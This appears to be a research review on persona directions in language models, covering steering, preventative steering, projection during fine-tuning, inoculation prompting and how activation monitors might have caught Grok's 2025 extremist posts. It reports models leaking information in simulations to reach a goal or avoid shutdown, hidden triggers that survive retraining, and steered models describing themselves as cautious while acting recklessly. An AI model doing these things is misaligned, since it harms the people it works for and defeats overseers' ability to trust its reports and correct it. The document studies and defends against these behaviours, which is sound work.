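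Removing a direction sets the model's projection on it to zero, which may also be the wrong target. Suppose the healthy model has an average projection of −4 and the misaligned model has 6. Removal brings the average to 0, only 60% of the way back. Restoring what the model has lost might work better. OpenAI steered with the "assistant persona" feature whose activity had dropped most in misaligned models, which brought the misalignment score below 1%. The two studies used different models and tests, so we can't compare the percentages directly, but steering can clearly achieve more than 36%.

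### Two traits at once

The obvious way to correct several traits at once, for instance to increase honesty and reduce sycophancy, is to add their vectors together. Zeng and colleagues tried this in Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, pushing towards both traits at the highest strength they had used for either alone.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both traits stayed strong | 64 |
| One trait dominated | 67 |
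| Both traits collapsed | 40 |

A pair of traits counted as collapsed if both scored more than 20 points lower, on a 100-point scale, when steered together than when steered separately. This happened to 40 pairs, a third of those made up of two traits that the model seldom shows by default. No pair collapsed if it included a trait that the model normally shows. This is mildly encouraging for steering towards the Assistant, whose traits the model mostly shows by default.

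Some of the collapses may come from the length of the combined steering vector rather than a conflict between the traits. Two vectors of equal length at right angles add up to one 41% longer than either, and two similar vectors can add up to one almost twice as long. Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. They also didn't test raising one trait while lowering the other, which is probably the case an operator would care about most.

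*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) proposes another cause. The first vector changes the activations that the second was designed for, so the second no longer has its intended effect. The paper introduces a way to combine vectors sequentially to deal with this.

### What a steered model says and what it does

Steering can change how a model describes itself without changing how it acts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered two personality questionnaires and, in separate sessions, played two games in which they could keep going for a larger reward at the risk of losing it. The researchers counted an effect only if it was much larger than the effects of steering along random directions.

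Five of the nine methods built directions from descriptions of people, such as thrill-seekers, and one of these followed the persona vector recipe. Each of the five was tested on four models, with two measures of self-description and two of behaviour, making 40 tests of each kind. These directions changed self-description in 31 tests and behaviour in none. Directions built from the model's own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 tests but had weak and inconsistent effects on self-description.

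Instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game seemed to affect both. But most of their effect on behaviour came from cues in the wording, such as a general push towards larger numbers. When the researchers removed those cues from the directions, only 32% of that effect remained.

The directions that moved self-description were nearly at right angles to those that moved behaviour, so the researchers could control the two separately. When they combined a direction of each kind with opposite signs, models described themselves as cautious while taking more risks, or the other way round, in 69% to 89% of combinations. An operator who asked a steered model about its character could therefore get a reassuring answer even though the model had become more reckless.

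The study covers only risk-taking in small models. It also doesn't undermine the main capping result, because Lu and colleagues graded the content of answers to harmful requests, and in a chatbot the harmful text is the behaviour. But the Assistant Axis comes from answers given in character, much like the persona vector that changed questionnaire answers but not choices in the games. Capping might therefore make an agent that sends emails or spends money sound like the Assistant without making its actions safer.

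Lowet and Kurzeja tested a model's actions in simulations where it had access to email and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown. Their trained steers and adapters almost eliminated the leaks. Steering can therefore change what an agent does, at least when the steer is trained on examples of good conduct. Nobody appears to have run a similar test with activation capping.

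## Can training be changed so that the persona does not form?

Removing the persona subspace from Nadaf's model after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers, but removing it throughout fine-tuning prevented them. A developer who suspects that a data set will cause a shift can therefore intervene during training and run the finished model without steering.

### Adding the unwanted vector

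To keep a model from becoming evil, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed adding the evil vector to its activations at every step of fine-tuning and stopping when training ends. They called this preventative steering. The usual explanation is that training on harmful answers changes the weights so that the model produces more of the trait. If the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less in that direction, and the model stays closer to its original character once the vector is removed.

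Suppose the original model has a projection of 2 on the evil vector and would fit the training answers best with a projection of 6. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce 6. If the developer adds 3 along the vector during training, the weights only have to produce the other 3, and the model's projection is 3 after the developer removes the vector. If the developer adds 6, the total starts at 8, so training changes the weights until they produce 0, and the finished model is less evil than the original.

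Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found that the real method resembles the last case at useful strengths. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on evil answers to ordinary questions and had a judge score the finished models for evil from 0 to 100. With intensely evil data, the evil vector at strength 2 lowered the score from 91.7 to 33.3. With milder data, the score fell from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil in place, so the protection doesn't come from just any disturbance during training.

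Before training, the direction in which a training step would push the activations had an average cosine similarity of +0.012 with the evil vector. Adding the vector changed this to −0.021. Both values are small because a training step changes many things at once, but the change of sign means that, with the vector added, the data pushed the model away from evil instead of towards it.

The training loss gives another view of the same reversal. If *α* is the strength of the added vector *v*, *L* is the loss and *h*ₜ is the activation at token *t*, then

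d*L*/d*α* = Σₜ ∇*L*(*h*ₜ) · *v*.

The right-hand side is the negative of the total push along *v*, so the loss stops falling at the strength where the push changes direction. In Grant and colleagues' model, that happened at a strength of about 0.75. At strength 2, the evil vector made the training text harder to predict, raising the average loss from 3.70 without any vector to 3.97. Yet the defence kept improving as the strength rose, and at strength 9 the finished model scored only 2.8 for evil.

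Grant and colleagues also tested whether relieving the pressure would be enough. Without adding any vector, they edited the gradient for one pass through the evil data. When they deleted its component along the evil vector, the model still became evil, scoring 89.6 compared with 90.0 with normal training. When they forced that component to point away from evil, the model scored 0.5. The model can evidently learn the trait through other directions when nothing opposes it, so "less pressure" poorly describes why the method works.

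But the reversal is only part of the explanation. Deleting the same gradient component during preventative steering raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, so more than half of the protection remained. The size of the reversal was also a poor predictor of how well the steering worked. For hallucination, the push reversed strongly, but the trait score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

Because the method can push a trait below its starting level, it also works on models that already have the trait. Grant and colleagues trained a model on intensely evil data, then trained it further on the same data with and without the vector. The model ended 61 points less evil when the further training used the vector.

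### What the added vector costs

Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi tested the method on a more ordinary problem in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). Teaching a model new facts can also teach it to state things it doesn't know. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased 20 ways. This raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Adding the hallucination vector during training kept hallucination at its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector after training reduced hallucination equally well, but accuracy dropped to 37%.

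Scores on the knowledge test MMLU held up under preventative steering, even when the training data were harmless, but MMLU doesn't measure safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on three models and also tested whether the models complied with harmful requests. They trained the models on hallucinated answers while adding the hallucination vector. At the highest steering strength, the two Qwen models complied with 4% to 6% of the requests in one test, compared with 72% and 91% without the vector. Hallucination stayed at 70% or more in all three models.

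That side effect improved safety, perhaps by undoing damage from the hallucination data, which seem to have weakened refusals. The sycophancy results were mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Each figure comes from a single run, so changes this small could be noise. Hallucination may also have been only weakly suppressed because Tang and colleagues added the vector at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it at every layer.

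Preventative steering can also block things the developer wants the model to learn. Grant and colleagues rewrote their evil answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. After ordinary training, the model wrote in capitals 99.4% of the time, compared with 50.8% after training with the evil vector at strength 2. Higher strengths stopped nearly all the evil answers but also blocked the capitals.

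A more serious problem is that the evil vector can stop a model from learning its task in reinforcement learning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding correct answers to school mathematics problems. Without a defence, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With the vector at strength 1 it stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%. This is probably because the model writes its own training answers in reinforcement learning. The vector distorts those answers, and the model learns to do mathematics in a state that exists only during training. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers are fixed in advance, so the vector can't distort them.

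### Projecting the direction out

A developer can instead remove the persona from the activations during training by setting their projection onto each direction of the persona subspace to zero. Later layers then receive nothing that the weights produce along these directions. Producing more therefore does not lower the training loss, and the model has to fit the data without the persona.

Nadaf did this while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% (95% confidence interval 21.3% to 34.6%) to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. The model gave misaligned answers in 58 of 83 groups of test questions without the projection and in none with it. Its answers were also more coherent with the projection.

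The persona subspace overlaps with the Assistant direction, so the projection might have changed the model's general behaviour as an assistant. When Nadaf removed that overlap from the subspace and repeated the training, misalignment was still 0.0%.

But the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. Its score for giving such advice on the training topic fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had set a maximum fall of 0.05 in advance. Since reckless medical or financial advice is itself bad behaviour, the projection may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, including the one in the training data. That would prevent misalignment, but it could also leave the model unable to write a convincing villain or recognise a manipulator. Nadaf didn't test either ability.

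A related experiment suggests that restricting fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to play a role on request. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along a set of directions that earlier harmful training had used. The model's preference for misaligned answers fell a little, but its score for portraying a capable bad author on request dropped from 9.31 to 3.50. When the same restriction was applied to random directions, the score was 9.56.

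The score for the narrow behaviour is also weak evidence in either direction, because Nadaf computed it from the same alignment ratings as the main result. Anything that makes all the answers better aligned must therefore lower it. The random control matched the persona subspace in number of dimensions, but the persona subspace may carry much more of the model's activity, in which case removing it is a bigger intervention than removing the random one.

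Drake and Eberstadt got a more selective result on insecure code. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA while projecting out a single persona direction, then switched the projection off for testing. Over three repetitions, misaligned answers fell from about 5% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% when a random direction was projected out. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent programs, close to the 10.4% with a random direction. Writing insecure code probably depends less on playing a bad character than giving reckless advice does, which would explain why the insecure coding survived but the reckless advice did not.

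Helena Casademunt and colleagues had already introduced this kind of training in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. They find candidate directions with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, interpret them to identify the unwanted ones, and project those out during fine-tuning. By Drake and Eberstadt's account, the method cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Nadaf notes a practical drawback: the directions come from comparing the original model with one that has already become misaligned, so the developer has to let the shift happen once before being able to prevent it.

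Projection has to act on the activations. Nadaf also tried applying the same projection only to the weight updates, which stopped training from writing along the persona subspace but still let later layers read it. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% for ordinary training. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result agrees with Grant and colleagues' finding that deleting the gradient along the evil vector does almost nothing. A softer restriction has failed as well. Nadaf reports that when Chen's team penalised movement along a trait's direction, the model learned the trait along other directions.

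### Steering away can backfire

Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona vector, rather than adding it, during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and the models became more misaligned. They ran three repetitions at each of two model sizes.

| Misaligned answers after training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.2% | 19.2% |
| Steering away from the persona | 49.7% | 28.4% |
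| Steering along a random direction | 15.5% to 19.4% | 12.0% |

Misalignment increased in every repetition. Random steering of the same strength lowered it, so the increase can't be a general effect of disturbing the training.

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that the optimizer compensates for the subtraction. In the earlier example, the training answers called for a projection of 6. If the developer subtracts 3, the weights have to produce 9 to reach 6, and the finished model keeps the 9 after the steering stops. Preventative steering does the reverse, adding the vector during training so that the weights produce less of it. Grant and colleagues' measurements of the push along the evil vector support this part of the explanation. The explanation is also consistent with the success of projection, which removes everything the weights produce along the vector, including any compensation.

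The researchers also claim that removing a persona direction helps only with certain data. Insecure code never states a harmful intention, and a bad character is only a shortcut for fitting it with LoRA. Before training, moving the activations towards the persona reduced the loss on insecure code faster than on secure code, with slopes of −0.52 and −0.37, while a random direction made almost no difference. If the developer blocks this shortcut, the model learns the coding habit without the bad character. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, and the persona is part of how the model fits it. When the researchers kept only the largest components of the weight change from training on this advice, misalignment returned gradually as they restored more components, which suggests that the bad character was spread over many of them. On this view, the optimizer compensates when a single direction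 is suppressed.

The second claim fits the other results less well. Nadaf also trained on openly harmful advice, and projection eliminated the misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues added an evil vector during training on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.8% to 0.2%. Both studies used LoRA, while the reversal occurred under full fine-tuning, so the training method could still matter. But the simplest explanation is that the outcome depends on the operation, since adding the vector and projecting it out both worked on openly harmful data and only subtraction backfired. Testing all three operations on the same data with the same training method would settle the question.

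The choice between adding and subtracting an evil vector matters for developers. Subtracting it is a sensible way to correct a finished model but a bad way to train one.

### Changing what the data imply

Inoculation prompting works on the same principle as preventative steering but needs no access to activations. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant", and leaves it out when the model is deployed. The bad answers are then weaker evidence of the model's default character, because any model following that instruction would give them. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an online service can do this by editing the data.

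Drake and Eberstadt used a gentler version, presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the share of misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and two repetitions also produced none in 800 answers. The model wrote coherent code more often, 87% of the time instead of 65%, but the insecure share of that code fell from about 28% to 10%. The inoculation therefore also reduced how much the model learned to write insecure code.

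An inoculation prompt generally has to name the trait it is meant to prevent. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, random sentences and neutral instructions left at least 95% of the evil trait. Prompts asking for sycophancy left 66% on average, although some worked nearly as well as prompts asking for evil. Using one fixed prompt also protected much better than using one picked at random from three. When the training data were sycophantic, the finished model scored 5.6 for sycophancy with one prompt, 41.1 with three, and 94.1 without inoculation.

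Inoculation prompting seems to affect the training signal differently from preventative steering. Inoculation prompts made the evil answers easier to predict, lowering the average loss from 3.70 to 3.36, and brought the push along the evil vector close to zero without reversing it. The idea that the prompt accounts for the bad behaviour, so the weights don't have to, therefore fits inoculation better than preventative steering. It would also explain why inoculation did little for models that were already evil.

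Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences on the same data. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after LoRA training on bad medical advice, with one run per row.

| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on medical questions | Incoherent on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 11.2% |
| Adding the evil vector | 0.2% | 29.7% | 1.9% |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8% | 52.5% | 4.8% |
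| Penalty for departing from the original model | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.5% |
| Mixing in 5% selected safe examples | 1.5% | 52.4% | 10.6% |

The third column shows whether a defence separates the narrow lesson from the broad change of character, which is useful to know even though a developer would rarely want a model that gives bad medical advice. The evil vector only partly separated the two here, since it left insecure coding intact but cut bad legal advice from 22.7% to 3.9%. Inoculation kept the narrow lesson in this model but cut general misalignment by only a third to a half across four data sets. It worked better in a 32-billion-parameter model.

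The method with the best overall balance uses no persona direction at all. Kaczér and colleagues took harmless question-and-answer pairs and scored each by

(*L*ₘ − *L*ₐ) / (*L*ₐ + *ε*),

where *L*ₘ is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on the answer, *L*ₐ is the aligned model's loss, and *ε* is a small constant that keeps very low values of *L*ₐ from dominating. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model finds unusually hard to give. They left out refusals and mixed the top-scoring examples into the training data. This cut general misalignment by 94% on average over the four data sets, almost as much as the evil vector's 97%, and it didn't interfere with reinforcement learning. Randomly chosen safe examples were less effective, leaving 4.4% misaligned answers on the medical data.

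The penalty for departing from the original model can block harmless learning that requires a large change in behaviour. It stopped one model from learning arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings.

Inoculation can also leave bad behavior that standard tests miss. The educational version of the insecure-code data is a form of inoculation, and GPT-4.1 trained on it misbehaved when questions used classroom wording. Similarly, Grant and colleagues found that most of the evil remaining after either inoculation or preventative steering disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training. Developers should therefore test an inoculated model with prompts that resemble both the training data and the inoculation prompt, since a score of 0.0% on general questions doesn't rule out a trigger.

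### Repair after training

If the persona has already formed, the developer can try to edit it out of the weights. Nadaf tried three such edits, and none removed the misalignment.

- One tried to separate the general bad disposition from the ability to portray a bad author. The edit damaged that ability at least as much as the disposition.
- Another subtracted the persona component from the weight change that fine-tuning had produced. That component made up only 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not selectively reduce misalignment.
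- The last edited the matrices that write into the activations so that they no longer wrote along the persona subspace.

Nadaf added the persona direction back to the activations in increasing amounts to check whether the last edit had removed the persona or only hidden it. If the edit had removed the persona, the model should have needed more of the direction before it favoured misaligned answers, but it needed the same amount as the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona direction again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear.

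These failures don't rule out weight editing. All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weight directions, and the results overlapped no more than chance with the weight directions through which fine-tuning had produced misalignment. Nadaf also measured the models' preferences between prepared answers rather than having them write their own.

A simpler repair is to train the model further. Drake and Eberstadt describe how OpenAI's researchers realigned a misaligned model with a small fine-tune on good examples. But in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a round of harmless fine-tuning lowered the misalignment score of a model that handles both images and text from 70.7 to 40.8, which is still high. A trigger may also still bring out the bad character when ordinary questions no longer do, as in the GPT models that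 Dubiński and colleagues retrained on up to 10,000 helpful chats. Preventing the persona from forming therefore looks more reliable than removing it, if the developer suspects the data in time.

The table lists the main results. Its rows come from different models, data and tests, so each effect can be compared only with its own control.

| Method and setting | Effect | Control | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
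| Adding the evil vector; evil answers, 7B, LoRA | Evil score 91.7 → 33.3 | Random vector left 98% of the evil | Blocked half of a harmless habit; a separate test with reinforcement learning failed |
| Projecting out the persona subspace; bad advice, 14B, LoRA | 27.7% → 0.0% misaligned | Random subspace: 27.5% | Narrow behaviour 0.902 → 0.000 |
| Projecting out one persona direction; insecure code, 32B, LoRA | 4.75% → 1.6% misaligned in the first run | Random direction: 4.4% | Small loss of the narrow behaviour |
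| Concept ablation fine-tuning; insecure code, 32B | About a tenfold reduction | Ordinary fine-tuning | Needs a misaligned model first |
| Steering away; bad medical advice, 32B, full fine-tuning | 19.2% → 28.4% misaligned | Random direction: 12.0% | Makes the problem worse |
| Steering away; bad medical advice, 7B, full fine-tuning | 24.2% → 49.7% misaligned | Random direction: 15.5% to 19.4% | Makes the problem worse |
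| Inoculation prompting; insecure code, 32B, LoRA | 4.75% → 0.0% misaligned | Neutral prompts left 95% of the evil in a separate 7B test | Weakens the narrow lesson; may leave a trigger |
| Mixing in selected safe examples; bad medical advice, 7B, LoRA | 19.8% → 1.5% misaligned | Random safe examples: 4.4% | Needs several misaligned models for the selection |
| Weight edits after training; 14B | No selective reduction | Unedited model responds to the same dose | Persona direction forms again |
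| Corrective fine-tuning; vision-language model | Misalignment score 70.7 → 40.8 | The same model before repair | Partial; a trigger may survive |

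## Would monitoring have caught Grok's extremist persona?

Screening data and changing the training process can only prevent shifts that come from training. xAI says Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 came from a change to its instructions. Nobody appears to have published measurements of Grok's activations during the incident, and outsiders could see only its posts. Any answer therefore depends on the public record and on experiments with other models.

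### What changed, and who could check it

On 4 July, Elon Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over the holiday weekend, xAI added an instruction to the system prompt it publishes on GitHub. According to Michigan Public, the instruction was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

Grok's worst posts came on 8 July. The PolitiFact article *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes several of them. After a troll account with the surname Steinberg called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists", Grok wrote that people with such surnames keep turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It later wrote approvingly that Hitler would round people up and send them to camps.

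Early news reports linked the posts to the line in the published prompt. Late on Friday, in an explanation quoted by Engadget, xAI instead blamed an update to code that runs before the model, which had brought back old instructions. xAI says it found the lines responsible partly through ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. Those lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, Grok then put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforced whatever views users had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech.

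| Pacific time | Event | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 July | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to its published prompt | Anyone |
| 7 July, about 11 pm | The update brings back the old instructions | Only xAI |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices bad replies and starts to investigate | Only xAI |
| 8 July, about 3 pm | The update's 16 hours end | Only xAI |
| 8 July, about 4 pm | Grok's account announces removals and a block on hate speech before posting | Anyone |
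| 8 July, evening | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line, and Grok replies only with images | Anyone |
| 11 July, night | xAI apologises and blames the old instructions | Anyone could read the statement, but not check the cause |

Outsiders could check the posts. In *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, Burke (2025) reported complaints about them and removals by xAI, and The Decoder, a technology news site, found some still online after others had disappeared. Nobody outside xAI could inspect the code, repeat the ablations or confirm that the model's weights hadn't changed. Outsiders also can't separate the effects of the two sets of instructions, because both were in force on 8 July.

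Some outside evidence fits xAI's explanation. The "politically incorrect" line had been publicly reported by 7 July, before the update that xAI blames, and the wave of extremist posts came after that update. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. They found two main causes for the 366 replies that a toxicity filter had flagged. Users had asked Grok to play a character, or Grok had copied a hostile user's tone. xAI says its old instructions encouraged Grok to copy the tone of a thread, but this explains less well why Grok sometimes brought up Nazi themes without being asked.

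KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This claim is too strong, even if the weights never changed. The lines that xAI blames mention neither Jews nor Hitler, and another model might have been no worse than rude in response. According to Marks and colleagues' view, such lines are evidence about what sort of character is speaking, and the model's training determines which characters fit that evidence.

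### What each monitor could have seen

If xAI is right, the update did not change the model's weights. A checkpoint monitor would then have given the same readings before and after the update, and there would have been no new training data to screen. Earlier in training, xAI could have tested how the model responded to provocative instructions. Those tests might have revealed a weakness, but the neutral prompts that Nghiem and colleagues used to monitor checkpoints would not have.

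A developer can also take a reading from new instructions before any user sees their effect. Karny and colleagues ran the closest test of this with their chatbot-design tool, which takes such readings for several traits. For each trait, they had another model write 25 system prompts, five at each of five intended strengths. The intended strength accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the readings for five traits, including toxicity.

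Those prompts described the trait they were meant to produce, whereas Grok's old instructions were to be candid, write in an engaging style and match the tone. The danger came from combining these instructions with a hateful thread, and a reading of the instructions alone would not include the thread. Karny and colleagues also chose the layer that worked best on the same prompts, and compared readings with the intended strength of the trait, not with the chatbot's later behaviour. Shorter prompts gave larger readings for similar content, so a threshold set on three-sentence prompts might not suit a long set of instructions.

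A monitor could have flagged a shift just before Grok replied. By then Grok had processed both the instructions and the thread, and a model's activations at that point carry some information about its coming answer. But xAI would have needed a suitable persona direction, a threshold based on Grok's normal traffic and a way to hold back a post automatically.

The threads Grok was replying to would have made the monitor's threshold hard to set. Migliarini and colleagues found that users often ask Grok to judge political disputes, so it regularly has to answer hostile posts. A monitor that responded mostly to the user's words would flag Grok's rebuttal of an antisemitic post as readily as its endorsement of one. To set a useful threshold, xAI would have needed many examples of Grok replying well to hateful posts.

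An alarm sent to staff might not have helped much. xAI says it saw bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live until about 3 pm, at least three hours later if "morning" means Pacific time. A monitor could have led staff to investigate earlier, during the night, but only automatic blocking or a prompt rollback would have stopped the posts.

Activation capping might have made Grok's replies less harmful without blocking them, but nobody has published a test of it on Grok. A floor on the Assistant Axis could also have suppressed the irreverent manner that xAI wanted.

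### Which direction would have served?

Distance from the Assistant is the easiest measurement to set up because nobody has to guess which bad character might appear. In the models Lu and colleagues studied, normal readings were a fairly good sign of safety. In Llama, however, the traits least like the default Assistant included edgy, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant, which is roughly the manner xAI instructed Grok to adopt. The zealot was also among the roles least like the Assistant in Llama and Gemma.

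Grok's ordinary replies could therefore have set off the alarm. In one exchange that Migliarini and colleagues collected, Grok swore throughout an explanation of why boiling water makes a dead animal's feet twitch. xAI could have recomputed the axis with Grok's usual manner as the default, so that ordinary rudeness counted as normal. But the axis would probably still have been poor at telling dangerous characters from harmless ones, as it was with the angel and the demon in Lu and colleagues' data.

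A direction for evil is more specific. According to Beckmann and Butlin, models with high activation along such a direction produce text about wanting to invite Hitler to dinner, which suggests that the direction partly overlaps with sympathy for Nazis. But praise for Hitler may not always give a high reading, because the direction might be active for open sadism and not for extremism that sounds reasonable.

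The vector might also pick up rudeness, if the malicious answers used to build it were ruder than the others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted separate vectors for evil, impoliteness and humour, so a developer could try to remove the unwanted part. If *e* is the evil direction and *u* is a direction for irreverence, both of length one, the corrected direction is

*e*′ = *e* − (*e* · *u*)*u*.

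In an invented example with two dimensions, let *e* = (0.8, 0.6) and *u* = (0, 1). A rude but harmless reply has activation (1, 10), and a polite but hateful one has (8, 0). Their readings on *e* are 6.8 and 6.4, so the harmless reply looks slightly worse. Removing the *u* component from *e* leaves the corrected direction (0.8, 0), which gives readings of 0.8 and 6.4. However, this correction also makes the monitor less sensitive to hatred expressed through jokes.

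An extremism direction built for Grok looks the most suitable for monitoring. xAI could subtract Grok's average activations on irreverent but harmless replies from its average activations on extremist replies to the same threads, so that style and topic largely cancel out. Both sets would best be collected under Grok's own instructions, because *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that trait directions change with the active persona. This recommendation is based on how such vectors work, and nobody has published a test of it on Grok or a similar chatbot.

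A truth probe, which measures whether a model represents a statement as true, would probably have been a poor way to monitor Grok. In *When Role Playing Do Models Believe What They Say*, Sturgeon and colleagues scored false statements on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures raised the scores of false claims those figures believed by only 0.05, and prompting also changed the model's representation of truth very little. Emergent misalignment raised the scores of false claims about historical evil by 0.28, with the largest increases for claims that denied atrocities or endorsed the people who committed them. If instructions caused Grok's shift, as xAI said, a truth probe might therefore have missed it. A large change in the probe's readings would be a reason to doubt xAI's explanation, but checking for one would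 require access to Grok's activations.

### Harmless facts that add up to Hitler

Training can also produce a Hitler persona without any extremist text. In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 took on Hitler's identity after fine-tuning on 90 questions and answers that fit Hitler's biography. Each answer, such as a favourite composer or a birthplace near the German border, is harmless alone. Dubiński and colleagues describe a version of this experiment that added ordinary examples and a formatting trigger.

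*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues) repeated the training without the trigger. GPT-4.1 then answered five questions about its identity, such as its name and birthplace, 20 times each. It answered as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the 90 facts and 99% of the time after five. Adding normal assistant answers to the prompt recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes but only 14% after five, so catching the change early has some benefit.

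They also put the facts in the prompt without changing the weights, which is closer to xAI's account of Grok. Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler about half the time with six facts and nearly always with 15. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. Under a later version of the post, a reader reported that Llama often commented on the pattern in the facts instead of adopting the character. The researchers agreed in their reply that a persona brought on by the prompt is largely role-play.

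Berczi and colleagues explain the abrupt change with a model in which evidence adds up as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a persona divided by the probability of its absence. In a simplified version, each fact adds one unit and the even point is six facts, so

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*k* − 6)),

where *k* is the number of facts. The probability is 5% with three facts, 50% with six and 95% with nine. The evidence rises steadily while the behaviour changes suddenly. An internal reading that tracked the log-odds would therefore give warning before most answers changed. Berczi and colleagues listed a search for a "Hitler direction" among their next steps, but there appears to be no published test of any persona monitor on this experiment.

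Screening the data for evil could easily fail, because a filter normally scores one example at a time and the threat comes from the facts in combination. Measuring the model's distance from the Assistant persona might work better, because every answer in the data speaks as a human with a life history, whereas the original model would normally say that it has no parents or birthplace. But facts about Gandhi would probably increase that distance just as much. A simpler test is to ask each checkpoint for its name, although this would miss a persona that appears only with a trigger.

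It is also unclear how far the trained model plays Hitler as a character. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) found that it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. The version with a trigger did the same. They conclude that the model brings up Hitler and Nazi ideas in any context. A direction for Nazi content might detect this shift better than one for the speaker's identity, but it would also react to history lessons about the Nazis.

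Researchers have had more success preventing persona changes caused by the prompt. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to answer prompts containing facts about Hitler as it would without them, using 200 such examples and 200 ordinary ones. The model then stopped adopting any of 44 personas, 43 of which were absent from its training. Training it to match its usual activations was less reliable. One such method gave inconsistent results, and another stopped the personas but lowered alignment in harmless cases. This kind of training might have made Grok less likely to absorb the views in a thread, but it would have conflicted with instructions to copy the thread's tone.

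### Simpler checks

xAI could instead have tested the new instructions on old conversations. It could have replayed recorded threads, including hateful ones, with the old and new versions of the system and had people or another model compare the replies. Its investigation suggests that this would have worked, because staff identified the responsible lines through ablations, which they could hardly have done without reproducing the bad behaviour.

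The choice of threads matters more than their number. If a share *p* of replies goes wrong, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* tests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing at least one bad reply in 300 tests is 95% if 1% of replies go wrong, but only 3% if one in 10,000 does. Tests that use ordinary questions about sport or the weather could therefore miss a failure that a few hundred hostile threads would reveal.

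The test also has to cover the whole system. According to xAI, code outside the model inserted the old instructions, so testing the model with the published prompt would have missed them. Logging the exact text sent to the model, with an alert whenever the fixed instructions change, would have revealed the added lines. Czopek reports that xAI had promised in May to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, after an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Either the review didn't cover this code or it missed the problem.

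xAI first responded by filtering finished posts. This approach suits Grok on X particularly well, because replies there are often under 450 characters and a system can read the whole text before publishing it. Checking the model's persona representations before it writes the first word would therefore give only slightly earlier warning. The advantage would be larger in an ordinary chat, where the user sees each word as the model writes it.

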